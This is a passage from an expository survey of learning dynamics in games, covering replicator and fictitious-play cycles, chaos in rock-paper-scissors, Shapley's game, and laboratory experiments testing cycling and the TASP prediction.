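| **Tit-for-tat** | 2.92 | 0.83 | 2.92 |

The only strict equilibrium is for both players to always defect, but the incentives form a loop. Tit-for-tat does well when enough opponents use it. Always cooperating then does slightly better because it avoids the cost of playing tit-for-tat, and defectors exploit the cooperators.

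In Galla's model, players keep a score, called an attraction, for each strategy and choose among strategies by softmax. Memory loss reduces the weight of older payoffs in these scores. With perfect memory and exact knowledge of the opponent's mix, players end up always defecting. With moderate memory loss, there is a second resting point at which players use all three strategies and often cooperate, and play can spiral into it. Mutation has much the same effect in evolutionary models of this game.

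Galla then lets each player see only N of the opponent's choices before updating. With memory loss of 0.01, a sensitivity of 0.1 and N = 10, play keeps oscillating between cooperation and defection, whereas exact learning would spiral in to a resting point and stop. The players slightly misjudge each other's mix of choices at each update, which pushes the state away from the resting point. The state starts to spiral back, but the next error pushes it away before it arrives. Because the spiral has its own rate of rotation, these random errors produce fairly regular oscillations, with a size proportional to 1/√N. The average of 100 independent runs closely follows the exact equations, because the oscillations in different runs are out of step and cancel.

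With the same settings in Matching Pennies, the damped equation has T = 0.1, and play should lose most of its distance from the equilibrium in a single turn. But if players update after every move, x keeps straying from one half, typically by about 0.17. With 10 observations per update the distance is about 0.06, and with 100 it is about 0.02. *Learning to play public good games* (2011) reports persistent oscillations of this kind in games with more than two players, again where exact learning would converge.

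Galla's calculation of the waves' frequency is accurate for large and moderate samples and still reasonable at N = 10, but it becomes less accurate for smaller samples, which are probably closer to those people use in experiments. The model also assumes that players can identify each other's strategy. Tit-for-tat and always cooperate look identical to an opponent who only cooperates, so real players would have even poorer information, and probably more noise, than the players in the model.

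## Games with three or more strategies

Sato and Crutchfield found that when learners forget nothing, any region of states keeps its volume in log-odds coordinates. In a two-by-two game, this volume preservation adds little because the constant of motion already shows that every path closes. When players have three or more strategies, most games have no constant of motion, and volume preservation is the main remaining constraint on play. Play cannot settle at a mixed equilibrium, but it can become chaotic, drift very slowly away from the equilibrium, or follow a cycle of pure strategies that takes longer each time.

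### Why mixed equilibria do not attract nearby play

Hofbauer proves volume preservation with a change of variables. Choose one strategy of each player as a reference, call it strategy 0, and describe the two mixes by the logarithms uᵢ = ln(xᵢ/x₀) and vⱼ = ln(yⱼ/y₀). With two strategies, u is just the player's log-odds. Under the replicator equation, ln xᵢ grows at a rate equal to the payoff of strategy i minus the average payoff. When we subtract the rate for ln x₀, the average cancels:

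duᵢ/dt = (Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)₀.

The right-hand side depends only on player 2's mix, and v changes at a rate that depends only on player 1's mix. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the logarithm of player 1's probability of paper divided by that of rock changes at the rate 1 − 3 × (player 2's probability of scissors). The corresponding logarithm for scissors and rock changes at the rate 3 × (player 2's probability of paper) − 1.

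A region of states expands along a coordinate if points further along it move faster, because the front of the region moves away from the back. It shrinks if those points move more slowly. Here a point's speed along each coordinate doesn't depend on its position along that coordinate, so the region bends and stretches but keeps its volume. Hofbauer compares the motion to that of a particle in an incompressible fluid.

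No interior equilibrium of a bimatrix game can attract all nearby play under the replicator equation. If one did, every path starting in a small ball around it would eventually lie inside a much smaller ball, so the ball's volume would fall, which is impossible. The same argument rules out an attracting limit cycle in the interior. It also covers mixed equilibria that leave some strategies out, because unused strategies stay unused, leaving a smaller game of the same kind. If only one player mixes, that player is indifferent, and nothing pushes the mix back after a disturbance.

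The argument does not apply to strict equilibria because they lie in the corners, where the logarithms go to infinity. A region of states can move towards a corner forever without losing volume, even though the states in it come to have almost the same probabilities. This is how two hunters in the Stag Hunt can settle on stag. *Hamiltonian Evolutionary Games* (Alishah and Duarte, 2014) credits Eshel and Akin with discovering volume preservation.

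The change of variables also restricts the eigenvalues at an interior equilibrium, which describe how small disturbances grow, shrink and rotate. Whenever λ is an eigenvalue, −λ is too, so if disturbances shrink in one direction, they grow at the same rate in another. An interior equilibrium can therefore be stable only if all its eigenvalues are imaginary, in which case small disturbances seem only to rotate around it.

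### Where a constant of motion survives

In a rescaled zero-sum game, we can make the two payoffs add up to zero by multiplying player 2's payoffs by a positive number c and adding constants that do not affect anyone's incentives. If such a game has an interior equilibrium (p, q), then

H = Σ pᵢ ln xᵢ + c Σ qⱼ ln yⱼ

is a constant of motion. Its rate of change works out as p·Ay − x·Aq. Both terms equal player 1's equilibrium payoff, because every strategy of player 1 earns the same against q, and every mix of player 2 leaves player 1 with the same payoff against p. As in a two-by-two game, H peaks at the equilibrium and falls without limit towards the edges, so paths that start nearby stay nearby.

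These games also have a Hamiltonian structure, meaning that the slopes of the single function H determine the whole motion, as the energy function determines the motion of planets. Alishah and Duarte extend this result from two players to networks in which each pair plays a bimatrix game.

All cyclic two-by-two games belong to this class, but three-by-three games rarely do. Membership depends on how much a player's gain from switching strategy changes when the opponent switches too. With two strategies, each player has one such number, and any two non-zero numbers are proportional. With three strategies, each player has four, and each of player 2's numbers must equal player 1's corresponding number multiplied by the same negative constant. A game with randomly drawn payoffs will practically never satisfy this condition.

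Even a small change to the payoffs for ties can take rock-paper-scissors out of the class of rescaled zero-sum games. Suppose a tie pays player 1 ε₁ and player 2 ε₂, both between −1 and 1. The game is a rescaled zero-sum game only if ε₁ + ε₂ = 0. *Complex behaviour in cyclic competition bimatrix games* (Olszowiec, 2016) shows that the equilibrium is a saddle for all other values. With ε₁ = −0.1 and ε₂ = 0.05, the eigenvalues imply one rotation about every 11 units of time. During each rotation, a disturbance grows by a factor of about 1.09 in two of the four directions and shrinks by the same factor in the other two.

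Other games outside the class have an interior equilibrium with purely imaginary eigenvalues, which looks neutral. Near such an equilibrium in a three-by-three game, play combines two rotations of different speeds. Let r and s be the squares of their sizes. Hofbauer shows that, close to the equilibrium, they change according to

dr/dt = r(k₁r − 2k₂s)

ds/dt = s(k₂s − 2k₁r),

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the payoffs. Both are zero in rescaled zero-sum games and neither is zero in a typical game. If k₁ is positive, a state with only the first rotation spirals outwards. If k₁ is negative, the first rotation shrinks, but it makes the second grow at twice the rate. Some nearby starting points therefore always move away, and the equilibrium is unstable.

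This instability would be easy to miss in a simulation because, under these equations, the state takes longer to double its distance from the equilibrium the closer it starts. Hofbauer argues that if k₁ is close to zero, many paths, some of them chaotic, can also remain in a bounded region around the equilibrium.

### Hofbauer's open question

Hofbauer ended the 1996 paper by asking whether stable, isolated interior equilibria exist only in rescaled zero-sum games. Three-by-three games are generically unstable, which makes this plausible but does not prove it, since exceptional games could still have a stable equilibrium. One place to look for such exceptions is among games in which player 1's payoff from playing i against j is the negative of player 2's payoff from playing i against j. These games need not be zero-sum, but k₁ and k₂ are also zero in them because exchanging the players reverses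 the direction of time.

It still seems to be an open question whether the replicator equation can have a stable mixed equilibrium in games other than rescaled zero-sum games. The nearest proved result is Hofbauer and Hopkins's theorem that only rescaled zero-sum games keep a mixed equilibrium stable under every form of noise. The theorem does not rule out a stable equilibrium in other games under a single learning rule such as the replicator equation.

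Most of the later work concerns a related conjecture, also by Hofbauer, that if a game's only equilibrium is interior and stable under best-response dynamics, the game must be zero-sum, up to rescaling. *Piecewise Linear Hamiltonian Flows Associated to Zero-Sum Games* (2010) states it as an open problem. Olszowiec's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Topics arising from 3x3 bimatrix games*, offers partial results and "presumptive evidence" that the conjecture might be wrong. A seminar abstract at IMPAN, the mathematical institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences, announces that it is false, on the basis of joint work with Sebastian van Strien and Dmitry Turaev. An announcement is weaker than a proof, and even a proof would not settle the replicator question. *Time Average Replicator and Best Reply Dynamics*, by Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat, shows that the time average of replicator play follows the best-response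 dynamics in the long run. A counterexample for best responses would therefore tell us about the averages of replicator play, but the state itself could keep moving.

### Zero-sum games: play comes back

In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, play never settles. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This property is called Poincaré recurrence, after Henri Poincaré, who discovered it in 1890 while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity.

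The proof combines the preserved volume with the constant of motion. Suppose we track a small ball of starting points and record a copy of it where it is after one unit of time, after two, and so on. The copies all have the same volume, and they lie in a region of finite volume because H keeps the paths away from the edges. The region has room for only a limited number of separate copies, so two of them must eventually overlap. If the copies at times 5 and 12 overlap, running the equation backwards by 5 units shows that the copy at time 7 overlaps the original ball. Some points have therefore returned to the ball, and a refinement of the argument shows that almost all of them do.

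The result covers a family of learning rules in which players maximise their accumulated payoff minus a penalty for extreme mixes. The replicator equation is the case in which the penalty is the negative entropy of the mix. The two players can use different penalties, and the result extends to networks of players who play zero-sum games with one another.

If a zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, players gradually abandon every strategy that no equilibrium uses. They then keep moving among the remaining strategies, unless only a single pure equilibrium is left. Biggar and Shames prove in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) that every zero-sum game has exactly one attractor, which draws in all play that starts in the interior. If the game has an interior equilibrium, this attractor is the whole state space.

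Recurrence does not harm the players' average payoffs. Mertikopoulos and colleagues bound a player's average regret, which is how far the player's average payoff falls below that of the best fixed strategy. For a player who starts from an even mix of three strategies and follows the replicator equation, average regret is at most ln 3 divided by the elapsed time, whatever the opponent does. After 100 units of time, it is at most 0.011.

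### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

A path that returns near its starting point does not have to repeat itself. In a two-by-two game, fixing the value of H confines play to a curve. In rock-paper-scissors, the state has four coordinates, so fixing H confines play to a three-dimensional surface, which has enough dimensions for paths to move irregularly.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found that learning can be chaotic in rock-paper-scissors. In their zero-sum version, a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and a tie gives player 1 ε and player 2 −ε. Their example is two broadcasters competing for the same time slot. Viewers prefer sports to news, news to drama and drama to sports, and if both broadcasters show the same kind of programme, one is better at it.

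Sato and colleagues measured chaos with Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which two nearby paths move apart. A clearly positive exponent indicates chaos. They started player 2 at probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for rock, paper and scissors, and player 1 at 0.5 for rock and a small probability for paper. The table shows the largest exponent, in thousandths.

| Player 1's starting probability of paper | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
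|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| 0.02 | 1.4 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 28.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 12.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

When ε is zero, play moves regularly and the true exponents are zero, so the first column shows the size of the numerical error. Three of the five paths are chaotic when ε is 0.25, and four are when ε is 0.5. Chaotic and regular paths are finely mixed, so one cannot tell in advance which kind a given starting point will produce. An exponent of 0.049 means a small gap between two paths grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 20 units of time.

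Olszowiec could not reproduce these numbers. With a different numerical method and longer runs, the largest exponents in the zero-sum game were around 0.0001. Values of the earlier size appeared only in runs too short to be accurate. It is hard to say who is right. The starting points that Olszowiec prints for other versions of the game lie close to the edges, where one strategy has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰. Play changes very slowly there, which would make any exponent small. Olszowiec's figures also contain errors. In the coordinates used, the four exponents should add up to zero because volume is preserved, but for one start they add up to −0.000027, about a tenth of the largest exponent. Both studies find irregular motion but differ on its speed.

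Sato and colleagues argue that chaos matters for rationality because even a crude forecaster can exploit an opponent whose learning follows a regular path, whereas chaotic learning is hard to forecast. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach a Nash equilibrium or become chaotic. But a player needs to forecast only the next few rounds to profit. Near the equilibrium, play takes about 11 units of time to complete a cycle, and even at the largest Lyapunov exponent in the table, a forecasting error would not double in that time. An opponent who watched closely could therefore still exploit a chaotic learner, much as the informed player does in Matching Pennies.

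This kind of chaos also doesn't reduce the players' average payoffs, because the bound on lost payoff still holds. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts it with chaos among learners who share an interest in coordinating but adjust in fixed steps. These learners' average payoffs fall below the equilibrium level.

When the players' payoffs for a tie, ε₁ and ε₂, no longer sum to zero, play leaves the interior. With ε₁ = −0.1 and ε₂ = 0.05, Sato and colleagues found that each player moves from rock to paper to scissors and stays near each one for longer and longer. Olszowiec proves that whenever ε₁ + ε₂ is negative, almost all paths that start close enough to this cycle approach it. When the sum is positive, Sato and colleagues saw irregular switching that never ended. Olszowiec finds this only for some payoffs, while for others play converges to a cycle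 on which one player never loses.

### Shapley's game

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win pays 1 and a loss or a tie pays 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each strategy a third of the time. This game is the usual numerical version of one that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964 to show that fictitious play can fail to converge. Shapley defined his game by inequalities that rank a win above a loss and a loss above a tie.

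Fictitious players in effect use the strategy that would have earned the highest total so far. Suppose player 1 is playing rock and player 2 is playing paper. Player 2 is winning and has no reason to change. Player 1's total for scissors rises until it overtakes the total for rock, and player 1 switches to scissors. Now player 2 is losing and will eventually switch to rock. The losing player is always the next to switch, and after six switches the players are back to rock and paper.

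| Step | Player 1 | Player 2 | Winner | Relative length | Player 1's average rock, paper, scissors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 2 | 1.00 | 0.59, 0.28, 0.13 |
| 2 | Scissors | Paper | 1 | 1.47 | 0.41, 0.19, 0.41 |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | 2 | 2.15 | 0.28, 0.13, 0.59 |
| 4 | Paper | Rock | 1 | 3.15 | 0.19, 0.41, 0.41 |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | 2 | 4.61 | 0.13, 0.59, 0.28 |
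| 6 | Rock | Scissors | 1 | 6.76 | 0.41, 0.41, 0.19 |

The length of each step follows from the totals. Player 1 switches from rock to scissors at the end of step 1 and again at the end of step 7, and player 1's totals for the two are equal at both points. Between those points, scissors gains on rock while player 2 plays paper, in steps 2 and 7, and rock gains on scissors while player 2 plays scissors, in steps 5 and 6. These gains must cancel, so the length of step 7 equals the combined length of steps 5 and 6 minus the length of step 2. In the long run, each step is about 1.466 times as long as the one before, and each lap of six steps is 9.9 times as long as the previous lap.

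This is why the time average also does not converge to the equilibrium. The latest cycle contains about 90 per cent of all rounds played so far, so the average keeps cycling with the players. In the long run it traces a fixed six-sided figure around the equilibrium, the Shapley polygon, on which player 1's share of rock varies between 0.13 and 0.59. The players never tie, and each player's average payoff moves between 0.41 and 0.59, compared with one third at the equilibrium.

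In Matching Pennies the corresponding cycle has four steps, but the same calculation gives steps of equal length. Player 1's lead for tails builds up while both players show tails. After player 2 switches to heads, that lead must disappear before player 1 switches too, so the second step lasts as long as the first. The same holds for the other steps. Each new cycle is therefore a smaller share of the total than the last, and the average converges to one half.

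In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) show that every four-step cycle behaves like this. It involves two players with two strategies each, and their payoff leads return to their starting values after one lap. If the game has other strategies, the players stay on the cycle only if the mixed equilibrium of the two-by-two game is also a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, meaning that none of the other strategies would earn more there. Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström had already shown that in a two-player game with an interior equilibrium, the average does not converge when play follows a cycle of more than four steps.

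Replicator players go through the same six steps in Shapley's game, but they switch gradually instead of jumping. Biggar and Papadimitriou report an earlier finding by Andrea Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer that the players' time average converges to the same polygon. This does not contradict volume preservation, because the cycle runs along the edges of the state space, where the log-ratios become infinite.

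Shapley's game and ordinary rock-paper-scissors belong to a family of games in which a win pays 1, a loss pays −1 and a tie pays both players ε. The same calculation shows that each step is 1.47 times as long as the last when ε is −1, and 1.22 times as long when ε is −0.5. When ε is 0, the game is zero-sum and the steps do not lengthen. Any penalty for ties therefore makes the laps grow.

### Which cycles are stable

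The preference graph of a game has a point for each pure profile and an arrow wherever one player gains by switching alone. Best-response players who move from one pure profile to another always follow an arrow, so any cycle they repeat is a closed walk in this graph. The graph contains many closed walks, but players would not keep following most of them.

Biggar and Papadimitriou call a cycle stable if an open set of starting points leads to it and all of them end up with the same long-run pattern. To test a cycle, they write each switch as a matrix that turns the players' payoff totals at one switch into their totals at the next, then multiply the matrices for one lap. In essence, the cycle is stable if the largest eigenvalue of the product is a single real number above 1 and players whose totals are in the proportions given by its eigenvector would follow the cycle. In Shapley's game the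 eigenvalue is 9.9, the factor by which the laps grow. In Matching Pennies it is 1. Play can follow that cycle forever, but different starting points lead to different laps, so the cycle is not stable by this definition.

The test checks a proposed cycle in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the game and the length of the cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou leave open how hard it is to find a stable cycle or to decide whether a game has one.

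They also prove that a cycle is stable under the replicator equation exactly when it is stable under best-response dynamics. The two rules differ only when a player's leading strategies have nearly equal totals, because a replicator player then mixes while a best-response player switches at once. As the laps lengthen, this mixing takes up a share of each step that shrinks toward zero. The replicator player also starts switching early and finishes late by almost the same amount, so the errors in the opponent's totals nearly cancel, and the difference between the two rules over one lap shrinks to zero.

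If no arrow in the graph leads out of a cycle with more than four steps, the cycle is an attractor of the replicator equation, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. Shapley's cycle meets this condition when a tie gives a strictly lower payoff than a loss, because only one switch then benefits the loser and none benefits the winner. James Jordan's 1993 game, with three players and two strategies each, has a six-step cycle of the same kind. If a cycle with no arrow leading out has four steps, the attractor is the whole square of mixes between the strategies involved, and play circles inside it.

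The preference graph is still not a complete guide. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, disproved the conjecture that the graph's dead ends always correspond one to one to the attractors. In some games, paths can leave the neighbourhood of the pure profiles and cross the interior, where the arrows no longer describe what happens.

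### What no learning rule can guarantee

Fictitious play and the replicator equation can fail to converge to Nash equilibrium in Shapley's game, but another rule might do better. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that a rule that reached a Nash equilibrium from most starting points in every game would strongly support the equilibrium prediction. Two theorems limit what such a rule could be.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that uncoupled rules, which do not use the other players' payoffs, cannot guarantee convergence to equilibrium in every game. The theorem covers smooth rules in continuous time whose direction depends only on everyone's current mix and the player's own payoffs, such as the replicator equation. It holds even for games with a single equilibrium, where the players do not have to agree on one of several. It does not rule out convergence in a particular class of games, such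 as zero-sum games. It also does not cover rules that choose at random or remember more than the current mixes, so it does not apply to optimistic exponential weights, which compares the latest payoffs with earlier ones.

In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) allow players to know both payoff tables and to follow any continuous rule, in rounds or in continuous time, that determines the next pair of mixes from the current pair. They prove that in some games, the shape of the set of equilibria prevents any such rule from both keeping play at rest at every equilibrium and bringing all other play to the equilibria.

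The games in that proof are degenerate, meaning that they depend on exact ties between payoffs, so a randomly drawn game would almost never be one of them. Milionis and colleagues conjecture that ordinary games pose a similar problem because equilibria are hard to compute. They also prove that in some games no rule of this kind brings all play to the approximate equilibria, at which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. This result holds if that amount is small enough, and a randomly drawn game has a positive probability of being one of these games.

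## Cycles in laboratory play

Players who noticed that play cycles could exploit it, an objection for which Posch cites a 1992 paper by the economist George Mailath. The incentive to notice is large, because a player who knows the Matching Pennies cycle through (0.8, 0.5) wins 70 per cent of the time.

Posch's counterexample is the pig cycle. When pork is expensive, farmers breed more pigs. By the time the pigs reach the market there are too many, so the price falls, farmers cut back, and pork becomes expensive again. The cycle recurs even though a farmer who bred pigs while pork was cheap would do well, which shows that people can leave a profitable pattern in place. The pig cycle is weaker evidence about learning, because it also depends on how long pigs take to raise.

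### When people exploit a predictable opponent

Experiments in which people play against a programmed opponent test the objection more directly. *Learning about learning in games through the experimental control of strategic interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2002) reviews several of them. In Bernhardt Lieberman's 1961 experiment, the experimenter played the equilibrium mix for 100 rounds and then switched to an even mix without saying so. People chose the best reply about 20 per cent of the time just after the switch and about 70 per cent by the end. In a 1972 experiment by John Fox, people faced a computer that chose one action 60 per cent of the time, and they chose the best reply in about three quarters of the later rounds. People also earned more than the equilibrium payoff against fictitious play, whose choices come in long, predictable runs.

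Shachat and Swarthout then tried opponents that were harder to predict. They used two games in which each player has two strategies and the only equilibrium is mixed. Pursue-Evade is zero-sum, and at its equilibrium each player chooses Left two thirds of the time. In Gamble-Safe, each player has a safe action that always pays 1 and a gamble that pays 2 or 0. Pairs of people played each other for 23 rounds. The computer then secretly replaced each player's opponent with a learning program for the remaining rounds. The program used either a reinforcement rule or experience-weighted attraction, with settings fitted to earlier games between people.

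The programs shifted towards the best reply to their human opponents, but too weakly to earn more than people did in the same position. The people did not exploit the programs either. Except in the row role of Pursue-Evade, they chose much as they did against other people.

People therefore seem to exploit an opponent who has a strong, steady bias or an obvious pattern, but not one whose probabilities drift slowly. Probabilities drift slowly in cycles under the replicator equation with small steps, so Mailath's objection is weakest where the theory is most exact. It is stronger for fast, regular cycles.

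### How far an imitator can be exploited

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, ask how much an imitator can lose to an opponent who knows the imitator's rule. In the symmetric two-player games they study, the imitator copies the opponent's last action whenever the opponent earned more. The opponent also knows the imitator's first action, plans infinitely far ahead and tries to build the largest possible lead in total payoff.

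In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Suppose the imitator starts by swerving and the opponent goes straight, taking a lead of 3. From then on the imitator also goes straight, and the opponent can never increase the lead, since going straight gives both drivers 0 and swerving gives the imitator 4 and the opponent 1. Duersch and colleagues prove that in every symmetric two-by-two game, the opponent's total lead never exceeds the largest lead possible in a single round.

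Rock-paper-scissors is different because every action loses to another. If the imitator starts with rock, the opponent can win every round by playing paper, then scissors, then rock, and so on. The main theorem states that the opponent's lead can grow without limit if and only if the game contains a set of actions in which each earns less than some other action in the set when the two are played against each other. The question came from an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which people managed a firm competing with a computer and, on average, easily beat every learning program except the one that imitated the better performer.

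Copying a more successful opponent is therefore fairly safe in many games, but harmful in games like rock-paper-scissors. The theorem does not cover Matching Pennies, which is not symmetric, so the 70 per cent figure is a better measure of what an imitator's opponent could gain in that game.

### Rock-paper-scissors in continuous time

Researchers have looked hardest for cycles in rock-paper-scissors, usually with a single population whose members all play one another. Under the replicator equation, a mixed equilibrium in a single population can attract or repel nearby play, depending on the payoffs, whereas in a game between two populations it cannot attract nearby play.

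Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) compared the two cases in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*. Their 88 students played in 11 sessions of eight and earned about $25 each on average. The table shows each action's payoff against rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

| Own action | Unstable game | Stable game |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 60, 0, 66 | 36, 24, 66 |
| Paper | 72, 60, 30 | 96, 36, 30 |
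| Scissors | 0, 72, 60 | 24, 96, 36 |

Both games have the same single equilibrium, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and an average payoff of 48. In the unstable game, a win pays 6 or 12 more than a tie, while a loss pays 30 or 60 less. In the stable game these sizes are reversed. If people gradually move towards the best reply to the current mix, play should spiral out to a limit cycle in the unstable game and in to the equilibrium in the stable game.

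Each student earned the payoff of their own mix against the average mix of the group. The screen showed a triangle of all possible mixes, coloured by each mix's current payoff, and students clicked on the mix they wanted. Most periods were continuous and lasted three minutes. In the "slow" version, a student's mix moved towards the clicked point, taking ten seconds to go from one pure strategy to another. In the "instant" version, it jumped there. Two other versions divided the three minutes into 20 rounds in which everybody chose at once, either from all mixes or from the pure strategies only.

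In the slow version, the groups circled the equilibrium ten to twelve times in a typical period, about once every 15 to 18 seconds, and in the predicted direction. Cason and colleagues checked the direction with a third game, the unstable game with two strategy labels swapped. The group then circled the other way on the screen, so people were following payoffs rather than a habit of clicking clockwise or anticlockwise. Rotation was statistically significant in every condition except the two versions of the stable game played in rounds.

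The cycles were wider in the unstable game than in the stable one, as predicted, but they did not die out in the stable game. They usually shrank from the first period to the last, yet groups were still about 0.10 from equilibrium in later periods. In the unstable game, the cycles stayed well inside the limit cycle that exact best replies would produce, where the typical distance from equilibrium is about 0.43.

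Cason and colleagues suggest that the cycles persist because players adjust in large steps. When everybody can change at the same moment, the group overshoots, and beyond a critical step size the cycles need not die out even in a stable game. The sizes of the cycles fit this account closely, since they were smallest with slow adjustment and largest in rounds with pure strategies only. Chance in a group of eight people could also help sustain the cycles, as random errors keep oscillations going in Galla's model of small samples.

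The results are evidence against the replicator equation as a description of these players, because it predicts that cycles in the unstable game widen until they reach the edge of the triangle. A model of noisy best replies fits the results better. But players could see from the coloured triangle what each mix would earn, so they could choose a best reply without memory or calculation. People who see only their own wins and losses might behave differently.

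### Groups that play in rounds

Other experiments used ordinary rounds, and some found no cycles. Cason and colleagues describe one by Moshe Hoffman and colleagues, which reports no cycles. In it, 30 groups of eight played 100 rounds. A tie paid 0, a loss paid −1, and a win paid 0.1, 1 or 3, depending on the game. Average play was close to equal thirds, the equilibrium in all three games. The groups strayed further from it than chance would explain only when a win paid 0.1, a payoff that makes the equilibrium unstable.

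Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, did find cycles. They had 360 students in 60 groups of six play 300 rounds, with random pairing within each group. A tie paid 1, a loss paid 0, and a win paid between 1.1 and 100 depending on the group. The mix of actions in the groups cycled slowly from rock to paper to scissors for every size of prize, although theory predicts that the equilibrium attracts play when a win pays more than 2. Winners tended to repeat their action and losers tended to change it. Longer sessions make slow cycles easier to detect, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

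### The average of a cycle as a prediction

Even if play keeps cycling, its average may be predictable. But under fictitious play in Shapley's game, the averages never settle, because players give every past round the same weight, so their beliefs change more and more slowly and the cycles get longer.

Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, model players who give less weight to older rounds. Beliefs then cycle, with every lap taking the same time, and the average of play converges. With a long memory and little noise, it converges to the average over one lap of the Shapley polygon, called the TASP (time average of the Shapley polygon).

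The Shapley polygon for Cason and colleagues' unstable game is a triangle whose corners, written as probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, are (0.694, 0.028, 0.278), (0.156, 0.781, 0.063) and (0.018, 0.089, 0.893). Paper is the best reply from the first corner to the second, so beliefs move straight towards paper and the probabilities of the other two actions shrink exponentially. Rock falls from 0.694 to 0.156, which takes ln(0.694/0.156), or 1.49 units of time. By the same method, the side where scissors is the best reply takes 2.17 units and the side where rock is takes 1.17. The full cycle takes 4.83 units, so the TASP is 24 per cent rock, 31 per cent paper and 45 per cent scissors.

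This point is close to the Nash equilibrium, so a researcher who looked only at averages could conclude that people had learned the equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues think this happened in pricing experiments, where sellers' average prices fitted a mixed equilibrium that is unstable under most learning rules. A later analysis of one of these experiments showed clear cycles in the prices.

The table compares both predictions with some of the 2013 results.

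| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 48 |
| TASP of the unstable game | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 51.1 |
| Unstable game, slow | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 49.1 |
| Unstable game, instant | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 49.8 |
| Unstable game, rounds, pure strategies | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 50.7 |
| Stable game, instant | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 47.6 |
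| Stable game, rounds, pure strategies | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 47.6 |

In four of the five versions of the unstable game, average play was nearer to the TASP than to the Nash equilibrium, the exception being slow adjustment in the first unstable game. This is weak evidence for the TASP, however, because average play came just as close to that point in the stable game played in rounds with pure strategies, whose equilibrium should attract play. Noise that pulls people towards playing each strategy a third of the time could explain much of the shift from scissors to paper.

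The payoffs are better evidence for cycling. Playing each action a third of the time would earn 46.7 in the unstable game and 49.3 in the stable one, but people earned significantly more in the unstable game. Cycling can produce that pattern because players who cycle avoid some of the heavy losses, whereas a pull towards an even mix cannot.

### A game in which the two predictions are far apart

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins had already designed a sharper test in *Testing the TASP* (2009), which added a fourth strategy, Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors. Dumb pays 90 against rock, paper or scissors and 0 against itself, while the other three pay 20 against Dumb. Dumb is never the best reply to a single action, but the Nash equilibrium has players choosing it half the time. In the unstable version, a win pays 120, a tie 90 and a loss 0. In the stable version, a win pays 150, a tie 60 and a loss 0.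 The TASP exists only in the unstable version and puts no weight on Dumb.

The experiment had 144 students in 12 sessions of 12. The computer paired them at random for 80 rounds, though a tornado warning cut one session to 70 rounds. Half the sessions paid $5 for 100 points and the other half paid $2. Higher stakes should make people respond more strongly to payoffs and so move them further from the equilibrium in the unstable game.

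| Version | High stakes | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 26 per cent chose Dumb | 37 per cent |
| Stable | 38 per cent | 42 per cent |

People chose Dumb least often in the unstable game with high stakes, as the TASP predicts. The Nash equilibrium predicts no difference between the treatments. Quantal response equilibrium predicts more Dumb with higher stakes, and the opposite happened. But people still chose Dumb 26 per cent of the time in the unstable game with high stakes, which is far from zero, and Dumb became more common over time in all four treatments.

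The estimated learning rules are also a problem for the theory. Cason and colleagues fitted experience-weighted attraction to the choices and found a sensitivity to payoffs of 0.010 to 0.015, but cycles in the unstable game require about 0.17. At the fitted values, the model predicts that play settles in both games, so it doesn't explain the lower rate of Dumb with high stakes. Allowing people to differ from one another improved the fit, but the estimates stayed far below the threshold.

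The students also reported in each round what they expected their opponent to do. In the unstable game with high stakes, these beliefs changed on average only 2 per cent less in the second half than in the first. In the other treatments, the changes shrank by about 24 per cent. This is consistent with beliefs that keep cycling, though beliefs could also keep changing in no particular order.

### Fixed pairs

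When the same two people play each other in every round, each takes only one action per round, so a cycle appears as a dependence between successive choices rather than a smooth change in the shares of each action.

Engle-Warnick and Hopkins (2006), in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, had 128 students in Montreal play 100 rounds in fixed pairs. The students saw both players' past choices but only their own payoffs, to make collusion harder. They were paid for ten rounds and earned C$23.90 on average, plus C$10 for taking part. The experiment used two games with three strategies each. One was a rescaled zero-sum game, whose equilibrium should attract players who use noisy fictitious play. The other was a symmetric game, whose equilibrium should repel them if the stakes are high enough. Each game had a low-stakes version and a high-stakes version with payoffs about 16/9 as large.

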